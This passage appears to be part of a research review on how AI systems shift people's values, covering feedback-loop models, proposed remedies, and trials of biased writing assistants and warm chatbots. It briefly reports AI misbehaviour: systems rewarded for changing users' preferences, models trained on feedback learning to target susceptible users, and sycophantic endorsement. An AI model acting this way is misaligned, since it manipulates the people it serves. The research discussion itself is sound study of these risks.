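The systems in these examples plan ahead, but the performative target shift that Großmann describes can happen without planning, if a company simply follows its users' ratings. The term builds on performative prediction, in which a prediction alters the thing it predicts. For example, if a traffic app tells thousands of drivers that a road is clear, the road fills up. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values* had already proposed treating human values and the systems that serve them as a single system in which each keeps changing the other.

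A small invented model shows how such a loop could work. Suppose that people who are used to frank friends want advice with an agreeableness of 2 on a ten-point scale, and that each point of agreeableness in their chatbot raises what they want by 0.6. If the chatbot's agreeableness is x, they want

y = 2 + 0.6x

The company asks people what they want and releases a chatbot at 2. Once users get used to it, they want 3.2, so the company retrains it to 3.2. They then want 3.92, and so on. The process stops at 5, because users who are used to a chatbot at 5 want exactly that (2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5). But the same people wanted a 2 before they had used the chatbot.

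A point where retraining stops changing anything is stable, but not necessarily the best outcome by an independent standard. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) finds a similar problem inside the training process. A chatbot's answers become part of the data its reward model learns from, and training that ignores this effect settles into a misaligned state. This feedback loop would exist even if people's preferences never changed.

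Feedback loops can also affect people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that when people and an AI learn from each other, they can become permanently confident of something false, because each treats its own opinion, repeated back by the other, as new evidence. In a group of 101, this happens whenever people and the AI discount each other's reports by less than a factor of ten. Other forces pull a group back toward the truth, and the paper leaves open how they would interact with this loop.

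### Assistants that hold people to their past

The most detailed model of a whole population comes from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Each person has values V, and their assistant keeps a record of those values, M. The environment E stands for the values that would best suit the person's circumstances. At each step the record and the values change as follows:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

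V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, α is how strongly it pulls the person toward that record, and w is how quickly the person learns from circumstances. Social influence pulls each person toward the average of their neighbours.

The effect is easiest to see for one person and one value, without the last two terms. Suppose E measures how far a woman's life calls for putting family before work, and it rises by v = 0.01 a month. After a while, her values and the assistant's record also rise by 0.01 a month, each some distance behind. The record closes a fraction λ of its gap each month, so λ(V − M) = v, which puts it v/λ behind her. Her own movement is w(E − V) − α(V − M), and this must also equal v. Putting the two together gives

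E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

With w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, she trails her circumstances by 0.1, or ten months, if the assistant exerts no pull (α = 0). If α is 0.2, she trails them by 0.5, or more than four years. These figures agree with the paper's own solution, which gives the size of the lag as v(α + λ)/(λw).

She may be unable to notice this. Her distance from the assistant's record is v/λ, or 0.2, regardless of the pull's strength, so the assistant seems to know her equally well whether the pull is weak or strong. In the model, people use an assistant more when its record fits them, so they can keep relying on it while they and its record both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

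Their simulations usually follow 1,000 people and their assistants for 10,000 steps, with 60 separate values each. A stronger pull left people less well adapted when circumstances changed steadily, and slower to recover when circumstances changed suddenly. Recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a shorter run with an extreme change, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

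The researchers call this value lock-in, but in the basic model it is a delay rather than a permanent freeze. They prove that the effects of any single shock eventually fade, so the lag lasts only if circumstances keep changing.

It can be more serious if institutions also follow what people value. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls the environment toward the population's average values at a rate κ. The speed at which society changes then becomes

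v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ is 0.1 and the other values stay the same, society changes at half its original speed when the assistants exert no pull, and at a sixth of its original speed when α is 0.2. This slowdown isn't necessarily harmful, because the model doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

### The term that reverse adaptation would need

These assistants pull people toward their own past. If circumstances stop changing, the record catches up with the person and the pull disappears. Reverse adaptation would instead draw people toward something they may never have valued, because AI supplies it easily. To represent that, the equation for V needs another term:

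k(D − V)

D is the set of values that AI finds easiest to satisfy, and k is the strength of the pull toward it. If E and D stay fixed and there is no social influence or noise, the person settles at

V = (wE + kD)/(w + k)

When k equals w, this is halfway between what suits the person's life and what suits the technology. The pull lasts as long as D stays where it is, so waiting doesn't help. If a new version of the AI moves D, people's values follow, and the direction test in the previous section checks for this shift.

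Tomašev and colleagues come close to this in an extension where the assistant's record is also drawn toward a fixed point C, representing values the developer has written down. They consider two communities whose circumstances suit values of +1 and −1, with C at 0. If the resulting pull is as strong as people's own learning, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. This would become a model of reverse adaptation if C, which the developer chooses deliberately, were replaced with D, which depends on what the technology happens to do well.

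### Proposed remedies

Tomašev and colleagues suggest adaptive alignment, in which the assistant weakens its pull on a person's values when they are far from what the person's circumstances call for, then strengthens it again later. In their simulation, weakening the pull was not enough, because the assistant's record of people's values stayed near the old ones and drew people back once the pull returned. This stopped when the assistant also updated its record faster.

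To do this, an assistant would need to know what a person's circumstances call for, and the researchers accept that a real one would have to rely on indirect signs. Faster updating also has a drawback when the danger is drift. In the example above, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the woman's lag from 0.5 to 0.14, but the same assistant would follow a growing taste for flattery just as quickly.

Another proposal is to train systems with shorter horizons, so that they aren't rewarded for influence that takes time to work. A horizon of two steps would protect Bob. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people distrust the site later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube experimented with longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon removes every incentive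 for influence. A short horizon also wouldn't stop the retraining loop, which involves no planning ahead.

Developers could also penalize a system for changing people's preferences. In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and other colleagues tested this on simulated users. In one comparison, the penalty cut the reward from 7.49 to 5.28 when judged by users' preferences at the time, but raised it from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by their initial preferences. Some of that rise is expected, since a system that leaves preferences alone should do well by the initial ones. The fall of about 30% in reward at the time may matter more, because that reward is roughly what a company measures when it counts clicks. Such a penalty would also discourage Diana's trainer.

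Kanwal and Tran's constructive alignment is the most ambitious proposal. They argue that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should control how it does so. Their model keeps people's beliefs separate from their preferences, and it distinguishes the system's actions from the design of the interface, which the company chooses. The system tries to improve a person's wellbeing within five constraints. It should not

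- set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments,
- leave them regretting how things went,
- move their preferences too far from a baseline,
- make their factual beliefs less accurate, or
- close off their options when it is unsure what they want.

The constraint on beliefs could separate Bob from Diana, because it uses information that their scores leave out. It would not help with the woman who came to prefer her chatbot to her friend, since she might not believe anything false.

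The limit on influence, which the comparison test draws on, is more relevant to her. If Δ(t) is the expected distance from the baseline at time t, Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the total distance from the baseline at any moment. This makes it more useful against gradual drift. If a chatbot moves its users' tastes by 0.2 points a month, the total shift passes a limit of 1 point in the sixth month, although no single month's change was large.

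Applying the rule would require a way of measuring preferences, a baseline, and values for B and δ, none of which Kanwal and Tran specify. They also recognize that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their proposal therefore requires developers to state which changes they consider acceptable but offers no guidance on which to choose.

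### How much the models can establish

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs. Each uses a single case to show that a particular objective can go wrong. They chose Bob's scores to seem plausible rather than measuring them, and they assume that the designer knows exactly how people's minds change. Real developers don't know this, so a real system might never discover that it could score higher by changing its users.

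There is some evidence that models do find such opportunities during training. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which training on user feedback taught a model to target the most susceptible users when it could identify them. In the paper's own experiment, training a model to satisfy users made it more willing to endorse what they had done, whether or not they were at fault, although it could still tell when they were. These experiments show that the incentive can change how a model behaves, but not that users then come to want something different.

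The models also don't show how common or how large such changes are. In the invented chatbot example, users end up at 5 if each point of agreeableness raises what they want by 0.6, but at about 2.2 if it raises it by 0.1. The strength of the pull toward what AI supplies is just as uncertain. With w at 0.1, a k of 0.1 moves people halfway to what AI supplies, while a k of 0.001 moves them only about 1% of the way. Records of use can show whether people later approve of AI's influence, but estimating k would require a comparison group.

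## Randomized experiments on opinions, writing and attachment

Formal models do not establish how strongly AI pulls people toward what it supplies. Randomized experiments can measure this pull in real people, at least over a few minutes or weeks. Randomly assigning people to systems makes this the strongest form of the comparison test. Most experiments so far have studied people who write with AI suggestions or people who talk to a chatbot every day.

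### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions a word at a time. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. A hidden instruction made its suggestions favour social media for half of the people who had the assistant and criticize it for the other half.

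People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. More importantly, in a survey after the writing, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Across the full range of answers, the two assistants moved opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. A shift of 0.22 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people, ordered by opinion, to about 59th place.

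Laziness explains some of the effect on the writing, but probably not all of it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Those who rushed favored the assistant's position more, but even people who spent four to six minutes wrote noticeably different posts. The difference appeared from the first sentence, whereas a series of good arguments would have persuaded people gradually.

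Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", in which a tool shifts opinions by making some views easier to express than others. This is closer to reverse adaptation than ordinary persuasion is, because people move toward the views the tool makes easy to express. But the experiment showed a change in opinions about social media, and people can change their opinions without changing their goals.

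The assistant was also far more one-sided than an ordinary one, as 86% of its full-sentence suggestions took the assigned side. The task took about six minutes, and the researchers measured opinions only once, shortly afterward. They did not ask beforehand because people who have just stated an opinion tend to stick to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end to recall what they had thought before the task. The assistants had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. If people misremember their earlier views, asking them whether AI has changed their views will not reveal much.

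*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments in which several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, corrected this weakness. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Suggestions that favoured the tests moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with unaided writers. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with biased suggestions shifted from their earlier answers toward the bias, while the control group did not shift.

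The first experiment also included people who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing unaided. Their attitudes shifted less than those of people who got the arguments as suggestions. Both groups saw the same ones, so the extra shift must have come from how the arguments were presented. It might still be a genuine change of mind based on reasons, since people may think harder about an argument when they have to fit it into their own paragraph. But about 30% of those with suggestions accepted none of them, and Williams-Ceci reports that their attitudes shifted too.

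Neither experiment tested whether the new opinions lasted. The effects of the dialogues about conspiracy theories that Tomašev and colleagues cite lasted for two months, but in those dialogues the AI argued openly with people about something they believed.

### What happens when people learn about the bias

The second experiment included a form of the disclosure test. Before the writing task, the researchers warned some participants that the assistant was biased. They told others immediately after the task. Neither message reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

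Participants kept their new opinions after learning about the bias, but most did not believe that the assistant had influenced them at all, and they called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the 2023 experiment, too, only 30% of people noticed a skew in suggestions that contradicted their own views, and only 10% noticed one in suggestions that agreed with them. Someone who believes the bias did not affect them has not accepted being changed, so keeping the new opinion is not enough to pass the test. A better test would be to show people their answer from weeks earlier next to their new one, tell them how far the average participant had moved, and ask which answer they wanted to keep.

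Money doesn't seem to make people much more willing to reconsider. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants selected a book and could keep it or take a cash bonus. After the researchers debriefed them, the share who kept the book fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the system had promoted it. Some may have liked the look of the book by then. The disclosure test depends on whether participants were glad to have the book, not on whether they would have picked it without the promotion.

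### Suggestions that pull writers toward one culture

A writing assistant can also have an unintended slant. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short pieces in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half the participants, chosen at random, got suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers didn't ask the model for Western answers, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

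With suggestions, the Indian and American pieces became more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure where 1 means the same content, a change of 0.44 standard deviations. The Indians moved toward the Americans' natural style more than the reverse. A program that classified the leave emails by the writer's country was right 83% of the time for unaided emails and 60% for assisted ones, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. An Indian who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while one with suggestions wrote about sweets, new clothes and "happiness and warmth".

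These results are less certain than they look. The similarity analysis compares every Indian participant's piece with every American's on the same topic, so 118 people produce nearly 7,000 pairs, and the statistical test treats each pair as independent. The participants also did all their writing in one session.

It is even less clear that the suggestions changed what anyone liked. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose sushi as their favourite food, but it appeared in three of the 36 essays by Indians with suggestions. The share choosing Christmas rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, and the share choosing an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%. Chance could easily produce differences of this size in such small groups, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Participants may also have accepted suggestions such as "sushi" to finish a paid task, without any change in their tastes.

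People often let an AI's wording stand even when it is supposed to express their own opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions and received paragraphs that AI models had written for them. The participants were asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways.

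Heavy use of AI may also make writing more neutral. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a study in which people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The proportion of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those who had no AI. This question is closer to people's values than fracking is, but the result doesn't show that AI made them less sure of what matters in life. Those who relied on it most may have had the least to say to begin with, and some people may have held a view that their essay didn't express. If developers try to learn people's values from such essays, they will partly be learning the habits of earlier models.

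### One chatbot in five versions

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. These are the experiments closest to the case of the woman who came to prefer a chatbot to her friend.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how much a chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship, while changing as little else as possible. Such behaviour includes jokes, professed feelings, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that goes with this behaviour. Adding the pattern, called a steering vector, while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. They set the strength, λ, to five values from −1 to +1, with 0 for the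 unaltered model. In a preliminary test, 297 people confirmed that the behaviour increased steadily with λ, and the replies stayed almost equally coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults who matched the UK census talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. About 89% finished. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and came back a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

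Before the main trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companionship apps. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model rate the relationship-seeking behaviour of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The ratings rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.3.

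### Liking less and wanting more

People usually want more of what they like, but a gambler can feel driven to play a machine he has stopped enjoying. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended and, at the start and end of the month, whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future. The table compares the versions with λ above 0 ("warm") to those with λ below 0 ("cold").

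| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points out of 100 | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| **How engaging the chatbot was** | 7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| **How likeable it was** | 5.4 | Gap shrank |
| **How helpful it was** | 0.2 (no clear difference) | Stable |
| **Sadness when conversations ended** | 6.0 | Sadness rose, faster with warmer versions |
| **Feeling understood and connected** | 10.3 | Feeling fell, faster with warmer versions |
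| **Reliance on the chatbot between sessions** | 2.7 | No clear change in the gap |
| **Wish for future AI companionship** | 5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| **Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool** | 14.5 | Stable after the first week |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank over time. With each session, people with a warm version rated it 0.17 points lower, while people with a cold one rated it 0.19 points higher. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these changes add up to about 7 points, slightly more than half of which came from higher ratings of the cold versions.

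People who spent a month with a distant, formal chatbot came to find it more engaging. This has received less attention than the finding that the warm versions became less engaging, but it is arguably closer to Winner's idea, since it is consistent with people adapting their tastes to what they had. They may also have learned how to get a better conversation out of the chatbot. The result for the warm versions suggests, though, that people did not simply come to like whatever they were given.

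Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. At the end of the month, people who used a warm version also wanted AI companionship more than people who used a cold one, after adjusting for how much they had wanted it at the start. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised this desire by another 7.5 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later, so the change seems to require repeated use.

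By the satisfaction test, this is some evidence of drift, because wanting increased more than liking. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than three weeks of growing attachment. Being sad when something ends is also not quite the same as wanting to start it again. The wish for future companionship is a better measure of wanting, although it records an intention, which people often don't act on.

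Kirk and colleagues also tracked changes in each person's liking and wanting. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign that dependency may be forming. Roughly a quarter of people would show this pattern if ratings rose and fell at random, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones, or one extra person for every 23 users. When people had both a warm version and emotional conversations, it was one extra person for every 11.

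Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because a machine that professes strong feelings makes people uncomfortable. People's wants therefore increased with the chatbot's warmth only up to a point. But the typical model of 2025, at about 0.3, was already close to the version that people became most attached to.

If developers training a chatbot ask for ratings after a single conversation, they measure a warm chatbot's appeal when it is highest. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will approve of it in the long run. Collecting ratings later would not necessarily change the developers' decision, however, because the warm versions were still 4 points ahead after twenty sessions.

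### Goodbyes, friendship and wellbeing

Because people's ratings of their own feelings may be unreliable, the researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, which took extra time. About 44% did so. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, which suggests that participants were not just being polite.

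The share of people who said goodbye did not clearly differ between the warm and cold versions, because many also said goodbye to the coldest one. Nearly 16% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to that version, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. People may say goodbye out of affection, courtesy or curiosity about how a rude machine will respond. Goodbyes are therefore stronger evidence for the effect of repeated use than for the effect of warmth.

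Warmth had its largest effect on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend or a tool. The average participant still thought of it as more of a tool, but people with a warm version were 14.5 points closer to "friend". They reached this view within a week and kept it. After a month they were also 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. A single conversation did not have this effect. These are changes in belief rather than in values, but they could lead to changes in values. People owe a friend things they don't owe a tool, and someone who considers a chatbot a friend might start to judge her other friends by its standards.

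The warm versions had no discernible benefit for people's mental or social health. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection with established questionnaires before and after the month. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05) in emotional health and by 0.04 in social health, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A warm version improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than a cold one, but this advantage also faded.

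The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. At the end of the month, people who talked about personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who talked about politics. Compared with the single-conversation group, the politics group had improved, while the personal group was about the same. So the personal conversations may have taken the place of something that would have done people more good, rather than hurting them.

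### Human relationships lose their novelty too

Perhaps people's relationships with chatbots are maturing rather than turning into dependency. A couple married for ten years may find each other less exciting than in their first month together, yet be far more upset at the thought of parting. By the measures above, their liking has fallen and their wanting has grown, but few people would call this a dependency.

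Kirk and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that excitement fades in good relationships, but say that attachment deepens in those relationships because people get something from them. In their trial, the sense of being understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. People became sadder to part from the AI even as they felt less understood by it. Their wellbeing did not improve either, which also suggests that their attachment was not growing because they were getting something from the relationship.

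This is a good answer but not a conclusive one. Over the month, people felt about 10 points better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones. The feeling also faded with the cold versions, so part of the decline may have come from being required to talk every weekday for a study. Nobody in the trial talked to another person on the same schedule, and the feeling might also have faded over ten compulsory minutes a day with a human stranger.

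Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) did include a human comparison. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. The chatbot's messages contained more expressions of empathy than the students' did, but participants were more likely to return empathy when it came from another student.

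UBC reports that the students who had texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended, while those who had used the chatbot were less likely to. Nobody was asking them to continue, so this is a better measure of what they wanted than a question about their intentions. Two weeks with an easy, attentive chatbot did not make these students prefer it to a stranger who might take hours to reply.

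### Other trials of daily conversation

The best-known earlier trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures whatever their assignment, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

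Like Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner makes little difference to wellbeing within a month. Their results provide no support for Kirk and colleagues' finding about attachment, but a more engaging voice is a milder change than a steering vector, and their sample was half the size. Neither trial can show how using a chatbot for four weeks compares with not using one, because everyone in the randomized comparisons used one.

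In a French trial reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the second, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the first group found the conversations pleasant. This gap between enjoying the conversations and being slightly worse off differs from the one that Kirk and colleagues found.

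The French result is the strongest evidence that talking to AI can displace time with other people, but it doesn't show that anyone came to want company less. Someone who spends half an hour on a task for researchers may skip a dinner she wanted to attend. People who choose to use a chatbot might do so only on evenings when no friend is free, in which case it wouldn't displace time with friends.

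Other studies have found benefits. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness after 15 minutes about as much as talking to a person did. It also reduced loneliness when people talked to it every day for a week. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely college students in China who used the companion chatbot Replika had larger falls in loneliness over five months. Very lonely students may have more to gain from a chatbot and fewer social occasions to miss.

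Companion chatbots are not always habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. A month of rising attachment in one trial therefore doesn't reliably predict what people will do after the trial ends.

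Studies that last a year generally do not assign participants at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship with AI was associated with lower wellbeing and less contact with people. Only 439 of them answered the second survey about a year later, and 108 of those, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots entirely. This suggests that the desire for chatbots does not grow in every user, but the proportion who quit may be different in the full sample, because the users who did not answer may have been the most attached or the least.

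### Whether anyone has measured a lasting value

None of these experiments shows that AI changed a lasting value. The writing experiments measured opinions within minutes, and the chatbot trials measured moods, attachment, habits, beliefs about AI and intentions to use it. The wish for future AI companionship comes closest to an end in Winner's sense, because it concerns what people want from their lives and rose among people given a warm version of the chatbot. But a person might want a chatbot's company and still believe that a good friend tells her when she is wrong.

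The death penalty is a harder case, since many people's views on it express deep moral commitments. A participant who moves half a point toward supporting it may have come to care more about retribution, or she may have accepted a factual claim that executions deter murder, which would change her estimate of the consequences but not her values. A question about the policy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

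After the writing tasks in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, every participant completed a short version of the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks how much importance people attach to ten broad values, such as tradition, achievement and power. The researchers used it only to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed, which they did on eight of the ten values. Because AI suggestions were randomly assigned, the researchers could also have tested whether the suggestions affected values by comparing the Indians who wrote with AI to those who wrote without it. They would probably have found no difference, because there were only 60 Indians and a few minutes of autocomplete are unlikely to change how much someone cares about tradition.

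The same questionnaire would be more informative if researchers gave it before and after a trial like Kirk and colleagues' and added questions about what people look for in a friend. Another useful measure appears in the registration for Fréget and colleagues' trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). They planned to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up personal AI use for a week. Researchers could use the amount as a measure of how much people want to use AI, and compare it with how pleasant they found the conversations.

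Even with these measures, a trial would need to run for many months, because lasting values presumably take longer to change than opinions about fracking. Researchers would also need to ask people the same questions more than twice, to separate real change from ordinary inconsistency in their answers.

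## Repeated questioning and the ordinary instability of values

Before researchers attribute a change in people's answers to AI, they need to know how much those answers vary anyway, from day to day and over the years.

### The same kidney, several times over

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues measured this instability by asking participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and sessions were about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognize them. No AI advised anyone, so the results can serve as a baseline.

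The researchers recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Two answers from the same person differ more often than this, because either could be the unusual one. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with about 11% for someone who departs from it 6% of the time.

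Keswani and colleagues use "response stability" for the share of times a person gives their usual answer. Someone who picks Patient A on eight occasions out of ten scores 0.8. They use "model stability" for whether a person keeps deciding in the same way. To measure it, they fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 new pairs and calculated

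(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.7. Sixty choices is a small sample for fitting a model, so some of the disagreement is probably fitting error. But scores were slightly lower when the sessions were further apart, which fitting error would not explain.

Some participants came to rely on fewer facts, giving increasing weight to the one they cared about most. Their answers were the most consistent, so a person can keep giving the same answer while changing how they reach it. These participants may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them.

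AI models were worse at predicting the choices of people who were unstable on both measures. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the most stable ones. The gap was 5 points when they trained one model on everyone's choices together.

Suppose a participant weighs five facts on Monday but only the waiting list by the following Wednesday. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI acting for this person should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. Wednesday's answers are a better guide than Monday's if the person had thought it through by then, but a worse one if they were tired. For people who keep switching, the researchers suggest asking more questions or pointing out the inconsistency.

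These results are about judgments of particular cases, and the values behind those judgments may be steadier. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) makes this distinction. A person who always puts equality before efficiency could still choose different patients on different days. The results also come from members of the public making hypothetical choices over little more than a week.

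Random changes like these mostly cancel out in an average, but they can mislead anyone who looks only at changes in one direction. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 people prefer a human adviser to a chatbot. A year later, 50 of them have switched to the chatbot, and 50 others have switched the other way. The totals are unchanged, but a researcher who interviewed only the original 700 would see only the 50 who switched to the chatbot.

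### Which changes last

Asking a third time helps to separate lasting changes from passing ones. If someone has changed their mind for good between the first and second surveys, their third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If the change was temporary, the third answer should be no closer to one than to the other. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into an equation:

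expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

A φ near 0.5 means people have a settled answer and sometimes stray from it, while a φ near 1 means changes last. They applied it to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. Most of the change they saw was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and in public behaviour.

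Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a different method on 536 sets of answers. A model of settled answers fitted the data better in 71% of cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, while the rest were unclear. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars showed lasting change in every group of respondents. All three are about what people do, so if chatbots are changing people, the change may appear in whom they ring for advice before it appears in the values they report.

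However, a four-year study could miss a slow drift. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six much longer-running panels and disputes the view that adults' values rarely change permanently. It cites growing evidence that values change after major life events.

### Generations, ageing and events

Many surveys question new people each time, and their averages can move even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger ones with different values replace them (cohort replacement). People's values may also change as they age, and events such as a recession can affect everyone at once.

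The political scientist Ronald Inglehart spent decades trying to separate these influences. He asked West Europeans to choose between "materialist" goals, such as fighting rising prices, and "post-materialist" ones, such as protecting free speech. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists among the youngest adults. A single survey couldn't show whether the young would become materialists as they aged.

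*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) follows each generation through 35 years of surveys, including the World Values Survey. Inflation pushed every generation toward materialism for a while, but they later returned to roughly where they had been. The average shifted toward post-materialism mainly because younger generations replaced older ones, though most generations also became slightly more post-materialist themselves.

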